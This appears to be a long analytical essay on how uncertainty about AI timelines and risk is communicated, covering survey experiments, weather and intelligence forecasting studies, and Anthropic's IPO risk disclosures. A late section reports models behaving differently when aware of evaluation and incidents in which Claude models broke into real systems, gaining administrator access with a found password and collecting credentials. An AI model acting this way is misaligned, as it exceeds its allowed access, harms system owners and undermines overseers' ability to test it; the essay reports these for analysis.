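They separate measures that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Governments will need technical experts and the ability to test AI systems whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume early arrival, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs assumes that disruption will come slowly. They also recommend a different signal for each kind of policy:

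- Security measures should respond when a dangerous ability first appears in a laboratory, before anyone sells the model.
- Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the latest forecast says.
- Help for workers can expand once job losses appear, but governments need to start on the funding and administration years earlier.

The main objection is that a sufficiently large catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution, including badly designed rules that could protect large companies from competition or hold back useful research. Sarma and colleagues accept this, so they favour measures that would be worthwhile on any timeline. But those measures still compete for money, and a planner needs rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on them.

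The probabilities matter more than some of the advice implies. Sarma and colleagues write that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has "limited operational consequence". That may be true when deciding whether to prepare at all, but a scheme that takes until the end of 2028 to build would be ready if AGI arrived in 2030 and not if it arrived in 2027.

Their advice on triggers is also inconsistent. They recommend explicit signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. Later they warn against committing in advance to specific responses, because the meaning of a threshold depends on context. But an agency that has promised only to reconsider can do so and change nothing. By contrast, OpenAI restricted Astra under a rule that specified in advance what the company had to do.

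Some evidence suggests that the dates people have in mind affect what they recommend. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The exercises were simulations, so participants did not have to bear the consequences of their recommendations.

Real decisions based on a range of dates are harder to find. In February 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because that was "about when we get to 50% chance of AGI". He was planning around his median date, which by his own forecast had a 50% chance of being too early. By Amodei's account, Anthropic planned for a range when it limited its orders of computing capacity, but it did so to protect itself against late arrival. A government worried about early arrival would instead have to set its budget by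 the early end of the range.

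## An experiment on near and distant dates for human-level AI

In RAND's exercises, people recommended different policies depending on how much time they thought they had. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether dates affect the public in the same way. They randomly gave people different years for human-level AI and found that the year made little difference. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) includes the abstract of their article, which appeared in *The Journal of Politics*.

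### The experiment

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would arrive and threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group received no timeline. Each text described experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news release from Menon's university, UC Merced.

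Respondents then estimated when machines would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

The experiment drew on construal level theory, which holds that people picture near events in concrete detail and distant ones more abstractly. If that applies here, job losses two years away should worry people more than those 36 years away, and make them more eager for the government to act.

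| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected date of job losses | No meaningful change |
| Worry about job loss | Generally no higher with nearer dates; only the 2060 group was significantly more worried |
| Concern in the three dated groups combined | Modestly higher than in the control group |
| Support for policies | No effect, even with the groups combined |

The news release first says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious". This conflicts with the abstract and with the release's later statement that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry.

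Neither document gives effect sizes or intervals, but the sample size shows roughly how large a difference the experiment could detect. Four equal groups would have about 610 people each. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 5.6 percentage points either side of the estimate. The experiment would have detected a true difference of 10 points more than 90% of the time, but would usually have missed a 3-point difference.

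Combining the three dated groups reduces that margin to about 4.6 points, which could explain the odd result for 2060. Suppose worry was 4 points above the control group's level in the 2026 and 2030 groups, and 6 points above it in the 2060 group. Of the three increases, only the one for 2060 would be statistically significant by itself, though the combined increase of 4.7 points would be significant too. But the 2-point difference between the 2060 group and the others could easily be chance. According to UC Merced, the researchers suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent date. That is possible, but the three dates may have had the same effect on worry.

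The increase in the combined groups is also poor evidence that dates matter, because people in those groups had read both a date and a warning about job losses. The warning alone might have raised their concern.

### What the design can show

Respondents were randomly assigned a year to read about, so the experiment is good evidence of how the year itself affects people's stated views. It didn't test caveats, because each group read about a single year with no range or probability attached. The results therefore can't show whether "2026, though possibly much later" would have affected people differently from "2026". Menon and Zhang asked respondents how confident they were, but did not vary how uncertain the experts' forecast was.

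The respondents also had nothing at stake, so the experiment measured effects on their beliefs and stated preferences but not on their actions. They were members of the public, and an official with a budget or a manager deciding whether to hire might read a forecast more carefully and have more reason to respond to its date.

### Why the year made so little difference

Respondents may not have believed the year they read. If they had, the 2026 and 2060 groups should have given very different dates for job losses, but their expectations hardly changed.

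That makes the experiment a weak test of the theory behind it, because an event can't feel nearer to someone who has rejected the new date. Suppose people who came to expect job losses in 2026 rather than 2060 became 20 percentage points more likely to worry, but only one in ten participants accepted the year they were given. The average effect would be 2 points, too small for this experiment to detect reliably. The results are evidence against the idea that announcing a near date alarms the public, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the public believed it.

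Another possibility is that people already expected AI to arrive early. In Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the median American adult in 2023 expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. People who expected it that soon would not have been surprised by a warning about 2026.

The survey did not define its terms, however, and respondents seem to have taken "general" intelligence to be less demanding than "human-level". The five-year figure, which implies 2028, is therefore probably the better comparison for AI that can replace workers. An earlier American pilot survey, in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, found a median probability of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2030. By contrast, Swedish respondents in *When Will AI Transform Society?*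 (2025) thought transformative AI developments unlikely.

The 2060 group was more worried than the control group. Prior expectations of early arrival can't explain this alone, because someone who expected job losses in 2028 should have found a date three decades later reassuring. But the warning about job losses may have raised worry by more than the distant date reduced it.

Views on policy may also depend on things other than dates. Someone who opposes a universal basic income on principle will oppose it whether the date is 2026 or 2060. An earlier paper by Zhang, from 2022, is subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences". Even for people who consider timing, a nearer date isn't always a stronger reason to act. A retraining scheme that takes until the end of 2028 to build would be too late for job losses in 2026, would be ready for losses in 2030, and could wait if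 they were due in 2060. Respondents who reasoned this way would have favoured the scheme most in the 2030 group, and a simple comparison of near and distant dates might miss that pattern.

The experiment can only partly separate these explanations. Concern rose in the combined groups but support for policies did not, which suggests that policy views are harder to change than concern. But the rise in concern was modest. If 5 people in 100 became more concerned and a third of them changed their minds about a policy, support would move by less than 2 points, and the experiment would probably not detect it.

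The control group's answers could help distinguish people who disbelieved the 2026 text from people who already expected early job losses. If most of the control group expected job losses before 2030, the 2026 text would have added little to what people already believed. If most expected losses around 2050, the people who read about 2026 and still gave late dates must have rejected it. The two explanations can't be separated for any individual, because respondents gave their dates only after reading. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the experts' forecasts.

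The results also cast doubt on an assumption behind some advice to policymakers, that when people expect advanced AI to arrive influences what they want governments to do. Sentience Institute argued that governments should expect more public support for AI legislation if people expect advanced AI within five years. The Swedish researchers worried that governments might spend too little on safety if the public thinks transformative AI is unlikely. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, near dates changed neither participants' expectations nor their policy views.

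Support for regulation was already high in the 2023 AIMS survey, where 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. But when the question asked about opposing such regulation, 37% did. Those figures add up to 108%, so the wording of the question must account for at least 8 points. Researchers who used such questions to test the effect of caveats could easily mistake a change in wording for a change in what people want.

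### Short readings for AI experts

Experts might respond more than the public, since they can judge an argument for themselves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Participants rated nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a short passage. In the first rating, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

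Field randomly assigned four passages to the experts: an outline of safety concerns by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a control, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the control article produced much the same response as Aschenbrenner's scenario.

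Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing each person's ratings before and after reduces some of the noise. Even so, if a typical statement's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two rounds, the difference between two passages would be uncertain by nearly half a point either way, so an effect large enough to matter could have gone unnoticed.

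The experiment would probably have detected a very large effect. Before the reading, safety researchers and academics differed by 1.3 points on whether AGI was too far away to worry about. A passage that closed that gap would almost certainly have produced a significant result, so a few minutes' reading does not seem to make sceptical academics think like safety researchers.

Some of the experts' comments suggest that they rejected the reasoning. One complained that the reading "extrapolate[s] naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and another compared the argument to old predictions based on counting transistors. A nearer or more distant date would not answer these objections, because they concern how the forecast was made. A range of dates might, if it allowed for the trend breaking, but Field varied the argument, not how certain its author sounded.

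### Changing how a number is presented

Presentation can affect people's views even when the main claim stays the same. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, ran seven experiments on statements about AI and job losses. One version of their example prediction is that AI will replace 77% of jobs, "including service, manufacturing, and agriculture". The other version has the same total but adds a figure for each sector (24%, 26% and 27%).

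People who saw the figures for each sector thought unemployment caused by AI was less likely and felt less threatened by it. They were also more supportive of AI research and more willing to recommend jobs that involve working with AI. They felt less threatened even when the version with the breakdown predicted larger job losses overall, though this effect appeared mainly in people who were comfortable with ambiguous information.

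Wu and colleagues think that readers treat each named sector in a list as further evidence and add them up, but average a list of percentages. If readers treat risk reports similarly, a developer could make a total risk seem smaller by itemising it. For example, a reader who averaged five separate risks of 0.5% would estimate the total risk at 0.5% instead of about 2.5%. Applying the findings to risk reports is an extrapolation, since the experiments dealt with shares of jobs and not with chances of catastrophe.

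These experiments don't test uncertainty either, because the 77% is a share of jobs and neither version indicates how likely the prediction is to be right. They do suggest that opinions about AI and work can change in a survey, so the lack of change in Menon and Zhang's experiment probably has another explanation.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers randomly varied the uncertainty attached to an AI timeline or to a developer's safety claim. An experiment that did this would show people the same central estimate with different caveats, as researchers have done with weather forecasts and intelligence reports. It would be most informative if the right decision depended on the caveat.

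The retraining scheme described earlier has this property, because it is worth building if the chance of arrival before 2029 is above 5%. Participants could decide whether to fund it after reading one of four versions of a forecast:

| Version | Enough information to decide? | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Most likely around 2032" | No | Unclear |
| "Around 2032, but it could be as early as 2028" | No | Unclear |
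| "Around 2032, with a 10% chance before 2029" | Yes | Fund it |
| "Around 2032, with a 1% chance before 2029" | Yes | Wait |

If participants understood and used the caveat, many more people in the group given 10% would fund the scheme than in the group given 1%. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of adding "as early as" to a date. Researchers could avoid deceiving participants by describing the forecasts as examples, or by quoting real forecasters who agree on the median but not on the spread.

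A second set of texts could test safety claims. An invented company would call a risk "very low" and add nothing, a numerical range, or a statement that its tests might have missed something. Participants would estimate the risk and decide whether to pay for extra checks before using the product. Researchers should also ask how much participants trust the company, because people who distrust it may ignore its caveats along with its claims. According to *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, only 23% of American adults trust AI companies to put safety ahead of profits.

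Researchers could avoid the ambiguity in Menon and Zhang's results by recording participants' own expected dates a week or two beforehand, and asking them afterwards what the text said and whether they believed it. They could also tell one extra group to assume the forecast is correct. If only that group responded to the caveat, the likely reason would be that the others did not believe the forecast.

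The sample should include people who make such decisions at work. This is feasible, since Merritt, Dominski and colleagues recruited 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain for the randomised survey experiment in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025). With four groups of 500, the experiment would usually detect a difference of about 9 percentage points in the share who fund the scheme. Detecting a 5-point difference would take nearly 1,600 people in each group.

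The test would come closer to measuring action if participants had real money at stake. Researchers can't wait until 2029 to pay people, but they could use a forecast that resolves within months, such as whether any model will reach a given benchmark score by the end of the quarter. Participants would start with $10, which they would lose if the event happened, and could buy full protection for 50 cents. Protection would be worth buying at any probability above 5%, the same threshold as for the retraining scheme. The researchers could also offer managers places at a free planning workshop and record who attended.

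## Experiments in which the uncertainty itself was varied

Menon and Zhang changed the year in a forecast about AI but attached no uncertainty to it. Researchers who study weather forecasts and intelligence reports have come closer to testing whether AI developers' caveats change decisions. Some gave people the same forecast with or without its uncertainty, others stated the uncertainty in either words or numbers, and both groups of researchers recorded what people chose.

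### Salting the roads

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) found that people made better choices when a forecast came with its uncertainty. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes what appear to be the same experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, 304 psychology students each ran an imaginary road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Every day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. They received a real dollar for every $1,000 they finished with above $24,000, the amount they would have had left if they had salted every day. A student who always made the best choice would have earned about $5 to $10.

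Under the cost–loss rule, students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%, because the salt cost $1,000 and a freeze without it cost $6,000 (1,000/6,000 is 16.7%). Going without salt costs $600 on average at a 10% chance of freezing, which is less than the price of the salt, and $1,200 at a 20% chance, which is more.

All the students saw a temperature. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw the same chance as a number of days in 100. A fourth group got advice from a computer that recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more but never showed them the chance. Anyone who always followed this advice would have made the best choice every time.

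Each student had 60 days on which the forecast missed by 3.3°F on average and 60 on which it missed by 6.5°F. The table covers the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first. The loss is how much more per day, on average, a student's choices would cost than the best policy in the long run.

| What students saw | Loss, accurate forecasts | Loss, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
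| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days in 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw a probability lost about a third less than those who saw only a temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. Advice did not significantly affect losses or trust, because students often ignored it.

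The probabilities helped most when the forecasts became less accurate. LeClerc compared 22 pairs of days, each matching a day in the accurate period with one in the inaccurate period that had the same forecast temperature. Salting was the right choice on all of these days. Students without probabilities salted on 63% of them in the accurate period and 58% in the inaccurate one, while students with probabilities salted on 64% and 72%. Larger errors had made freezing more likely without changing the forecast temperature, so only the students with probabilities could see that the risk had risen.

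In LeClerc's experiment, students who saw probabilities had more trust overall. Inaccurate forecasts reduced trust in every group, and the reduction was not detectably smaller for students who saw probabilities. These results support a weaker claim than LeClerc's conclusion that uncertainty estimates act as "a sort of insulation against distrust".

### When probabilities did not help

The other 134 students saw the inaccurate forecasts first, and for them the benefit disappeared. Even after the forecasts improved, the students who saw percentages lost $165 a day and those who saw only temperatures lost $179, which was not a significant difference. This group also trusted the accurate forecasts less than the students who saw the accurate forecasts first (2.36 against 2.86).

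This was unwarranted, because the probabilities were reliable throughout and it froze about as often as they indicated. Only the single-temperature forecasts had been far off. People who first hear about AI timelines through a date that turned out wrong may similarly pay little attention to the interval around the next date, even if it is well calibrated.

The probabilities also had a drawback. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, students who saw a percentage wrongly withheld salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only a temperature. But withholding salt at a 20% chance costs only $200 more than salting, and the students who saw a percentage more than made up for these mistakes by wasting less salt on safe days and salting more often when the risk was high.

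The students' explanations suggest why they made these mistakes. Only two of the 155 who saw probabilities described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. The few who named a cut-off put it at about 31% or 27 days in 100, far above the correct 17%, so a 20% chance probably seemed too low to justify paying for salt.

Printing a number beside "very low" may therefore not be enough. For a catastrophe, the threshold for action may be 0.01% or lower. If students treated 20% as negligible when they knew both the cost and the penalty, many readers will probably treat 0.1% the same way, even when it justifies a safeguard.

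In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained the reasoning behind the advice to some of them, either by working through the 17% calculation or by describing the long-run benefit. Neither explanation significantly improved trust or the overall value of the students' choices, although advice did reduce mistakes near the threshold.

In a third experiment, with 178 students, he combined advice with probabilities. Students who saw both made better choices overall than those who saw only a temperature, but the combination did not solve the problem of small risks that are worth acting on. When the probability was between 17% and 23%, they still withheld salt 60% of the time if they saw percentages and 51% if they saw days in 100, compared with 55% for the temperature-only group.

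Other experiments also support a general benefit from showing uncertainty. In *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2012), Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues paid University of Exeter students for correctly choosing the most probable temperature outcome. Students who saw the uncertainty chose better on average, and there were signs that they learned as the experiment went on. LeClerc and Joslyn later gave 354 students a salting task with different numbers of false alarms. Their results suggested that bad weather warnings are most effective when they include a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

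The review *Decisions With Uncertainty* explains why these results look more encouraging than earlier research on how badly people reason with probabilities. The earlier studies measured people against a rational standard, while the weather experiments compared people with and without uncertainty information. Even with probabilities, LeClerc's students fell well short of the best policy, but they came closer to it than students who weren't given probabilities.

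### Words and numbers for national security officials

The weather experiments compared forecasts that stated uncertainty in numbers with forecasts that stated none. A developer that already writes "very low" is choosing between words and numbers instead. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the worry that numbers make a judgement look more scientific than it is and so encourage people to take risks.

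Researchers gave 208 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, three invented decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some officials read the chances in words, such as "likely", and others read percentages. Each official then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information. The researchers also tested 1,458 people online, and gave a second group of 199 officials one version of the hostage decision.

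| Respondents | Decision | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All three | −0.45 |

Numbers made people more willing to wait for information and did not make anyone consistently more willing to act. In the second group of officials, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

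According to the paper's summary, decision makers who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions. For the officials, the evidence comes mainly from the hostage rescue. The first group judged nine versions of the three decisions, and support dropped significantly in only one (p = 0.03). If the nine tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about a quarter of the time. The second group saw the same version and responded in nearly the same way, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

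One reason for the drop may be that the words sounded more favourable than the analysts' estimates. The hostages were "likely" to be at the site and, if they were, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. The officials who saw numbers read 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of success. Someone who took the words to mean 75% and 90% would have put it at about 68%.

If so, numbers could have the opposite effect in an AI risk report. Readers tend to take "very unlikely" to mean a higher chance than the writer intends, so a figure such as 0.1% might reassure them and make them less willing to pay for precautions. Friedman and colleagues did not establish whether the extra caution in their experiment came from weighing the risks more carefully or from a dislike of relying on numbers. The decisions were fictional and had no right answer, so the results can't show that the cautious officials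 chose better.

### Numbers and the people who produce them

Asking experts for numbers can also change how confident their judgements are. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the first group of officials and 1,561 people online for the probability that each of 35 statements was true, such as "Russia's economy grew in 2014". Some answered with percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same set of values before scoring them.

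The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the gap among the people online was 11%. Both groups gave answers too close to 0% and 100% when they could choose any number. The officials' gap shrank to between 6% and 11% when the phrases were scored in other ways. The more accurate half of the respondents showed no significant difference, so the gap came mostly from people who were poor at judging probabilities anyway.

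Brief training may reduce overconfidence. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly improved performance (Friedman, 2025, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*). A developer that starts to put numbers in its risk reports should therefore train the people who supply them and record their forecasts on questions that resolve quickly.

Magne Jørgensen and colleagues have found that when software professionals are 90% sure that a range will contain the effort a project takes, it does so only about 60–70% of the time. Managers also tended to prefer estimators who gave narrow ranges, which they took as a sign of skill. An expert who gives an honestly wide range may therefore look less competent than an overconfident colleague. AI developers could face the same pressure from investors and customers to give narrow ranges, and a reader can't tell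 from a narrow range whether the developer knows a lot or has underestimated its uncertainty.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies may also leave out ranges because they expect to lose readers' trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They presented facts on subjects such as migration and global warming with a numerical range, with a verbal statement of uncertainty, or with neither.

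People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. Readers can see from a range how far off a figure might be, but have to guess when told only that it "could be higher or lower". The results weaken the argument that a range would destroy confidence in a developer's report. However, the experiments used ordinary statistics, and a company reporting on the danger of its own product starts with less trust and has more reason to skew the figure.

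### Putting the hedge in the right place

A caveat can also fail because the writer attached it to the wrong claim. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (September 2026). A person describes a piece, and an AI model picks it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see the model's choice and has to rely on its message.

The researchers showed recordings of the game to 210 British adults, who decided whether to accept each of the model's choices or to do something else, such as asking it to explain. The model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one kind of message:

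| The model's message | Wrong choices accepted | Correct choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong choices | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right choices from wrong ones. Descriptions helped, and accurate hedges helped more. The researchers, who knew the answers, put hedges on about half of the wrong choices. People accepted those choices 59% of the time with the description alone and 34% of the time with the hedge.

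In real use, the correct answers aren't available in advance, so the researchers also placed hedges using the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong choices, but hedging at random would have done nearly as well because 64% of all the choices were wrong. When a correct choice was hedged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. People also accepted slightly more of the errors that carried no hedge, 62% against 56%, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

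Each group contained only 41 to 43 people. The fall from 59% to 34% was statistically significant, but the differences between the model-placed hedges and the plain descriptions were not. The figures for misplaced hedges on correct choices come from just 13 moments in the game. Participants judged recordings, so nothing happened to them if they were wrong.

Poelitz and colleagues review earlier experiments that raise similar concerns. In one, hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less likely to accept an AI system's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. In another, people relied more on recommendations with high confidence scores, but their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for them were also hard for the system.

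Like a model hedging its own answers, a developer describing its model can hedge only the claims it has reason to doubt. Anthropic, for example, could not have warned of the gap in its bioweapon filters before discovering it. If a report hedges some claims carefully, readers may trust the rest too much. Hedging every claim equally would avoid that but would not help readers find the weak ones.

### Which conditions hold for an AI risk report

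Uncertainty improved choices most clearly in the road-salting task, which was much simpler than the decisions that follow from an AI risk report:

| Condition | Road-salting task | Reader of an AI risk report |
|---|---|---|
| A clear action | Salt or don't salt | Often none |
| A known cost and loss | $1,000 and $6,000 | Some costs known, the loss mostly unknown |
| A numerical format | "20% chance" | Usually "very low" or "low" |
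| Repeated feedback | The actual temperature, 120 times | Rare, and almost none for catastrophes |
| Reliable probabilities | Built into the task | Unknown |

The experiments did not remove these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which are essential. For example, every student in the salting task saw the actual temperature after each choice, and none received a verbal hedge instead of a number. The evidence that feedback matters is indirect. Marimo and colleagues saw signs of learning, and Poelitz and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did.

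Whether the first condition holds depends on the reader. A member of the public who learns that Anthropic has moved a risk from "very low" to "low" has little to decide. A bank considering whether to let a model run unattended on its systems has a clear choice, and can estimate the cost of extra monitoring and the damage from an ordinary failure. But the rating in the report covers catastrophic risk across all of Anthropic's models, so it doesn't give the bank the probability it needs.

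Officials can choose whether to fund testing or require safeguards, and they can often estimate what either would cost. They have much less evidence about how large a loss would be or how likely it is. If the size of the loss is uncertain enough, even a precise estimate of its probability would not settle the decision.

Even a reliable probability would not show how good the evidence behind it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, observe that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define "confidence" separately from probability. Anthropic's readers may have the same difficulty when it says it is "less confident" about automated research.

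The people inside a developer who decide on its safeguards are best placed to use its uncertainty. For Astra, OpenAI's staff published no probability and had no history of similar models to learn from, but they had specific work they could pause and a rule for when to pause it.

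## Anthropic's share prospectus: warnings written for investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the registration statement for its first public sale of shares. Companies file this document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, and its main part is the prospectus that investors read before buying. In it, Anthropic describes many of the dangers covered in its risk reports.

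### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft in June, and Reuters saw a version in late September. Wang and Soni, who reported on that draft, counted about 80 pages of risk factors in its 261-page main body and 48 pages about the business. The public version had 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That is twice the share in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

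In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A long list of risks therefore doesn't show that a company is dangerous. Anthropic's list included its dependence on Taiwanese chip factories, local opposition to data centres and the loss of key staff.

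The warning about extinction was much less common. Wang and Soni wrote that few public companies, if any, had suggested that their technology could wipe out humanity. Anthropic said in its public filing that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". The company added that it tried to reduce such risks but could give "no assurance" of success.

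That sentence contains three caveats: "sufficiently advanced", "could" and "if". *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report on the September draft, opened without any of them, saying that Anthropic's technology "poses" existential risks.

Investors can't tell from the caveats how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, while stressing that the risk from current models is low. The word "could" in the prospectus is compatible with his figure and with one in a million. The condition is also vague because it doesn't identify who might develop AI irresponsibly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complained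 that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

### Two risks, described to different readers

Anthropic was blunter with investors about the limits of its safety tests. In the September draft, it wrote that models' potential awareness of being evaluated "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

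Anthropic's safety documents treat the same problem as one consideration among many. The August risk report gave an overall rating of "low" despite it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail the measurements in the system card for Mythos 5.2, a later model. An investigator inspected the model's internal states in transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, meaning that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

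cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. To see why this matters, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and that awareness prevents all misbehaviour in the 43% of tests it affects. If the tests are otherwise alike, the model misbehaves in about 1.8% of the rest, less than double the observed rate. But if the measurements miss many cases and awareness actually affects 95% of tests, the rate in the rest is 20%. The system card gives technical readers one of the numbers they need, while the sentence in the draft prospectus gave investors none. Investors, however, saw the limitation stated on its own, without a reassuring rating beside it.

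Anthropic also gave different readers different accounts of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests.

| Readers | How Anthropic presented the incidents |
|---|---|
| Readers of the August risk report | A reason to raise its rating of misalignment risk |
| Technical readers, September | The result of a misconfigured test, with an account of the search for other cases |
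| Congress | "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" |
| Investors, October | Intrusions into real systems, in a filing that also warned of liability for safety incidents |

According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduced, the wording for Congress comes from a letter that Anthropic later walked back. The letter contrasted misconfiguration with "evidence of misaligned goals".

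The account for investors gave more detail. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, an early model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

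These descriptions don't contradict one another on the facts. A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not everything they did there, and Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating suggests that it saw more in the incidents than a faulty set-up. A member of Congress who read only the letter would have had little reason to conclude that.

### What a caveat does in securities law

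Anthropic had to publish risk factors because Item 105 of Regulation S-K, an SEC disclosure rule, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. The rule discourages companies from presenting generic risks that could apply to any company. Because it concerns danger to the investment, companies describe harm to other people partly by its effect on the business. Anthropic, for example, warned that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

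Leaving out a warning can be expensive, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the issuing company's liability "virtually absolute".

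A caveat can also protect a company whose forecast turns out wrong. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections, that come with "meaningful cautionary statements" about why results might differ. But the safe harbour in section 27A of the Securities Act excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A company in Anthropic's position has to rely instead on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed and under which specific warnings can make it unreasonable for an investor to rely on a forecast.

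The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the doctrine in *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993). Investors who had bought bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino sued over a statement in the prospectus that its owners believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The court rejected the claim because the prospectus had also warned of specific problems, including strong competition and the casino's lack of operating history. It said a vague or boilerplate disclaimer would ordinarily not have been enough.

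This gives companies a reason to write long and specific lists. A warning tied to a particular claim protects them more than a general statement that "we cannot assure you" of success, which offers little protection. Anthropic told investors that "we do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If growth slows, that sentence will make it harder for shareholders to argue that Anthropic led them to expect otherwise.

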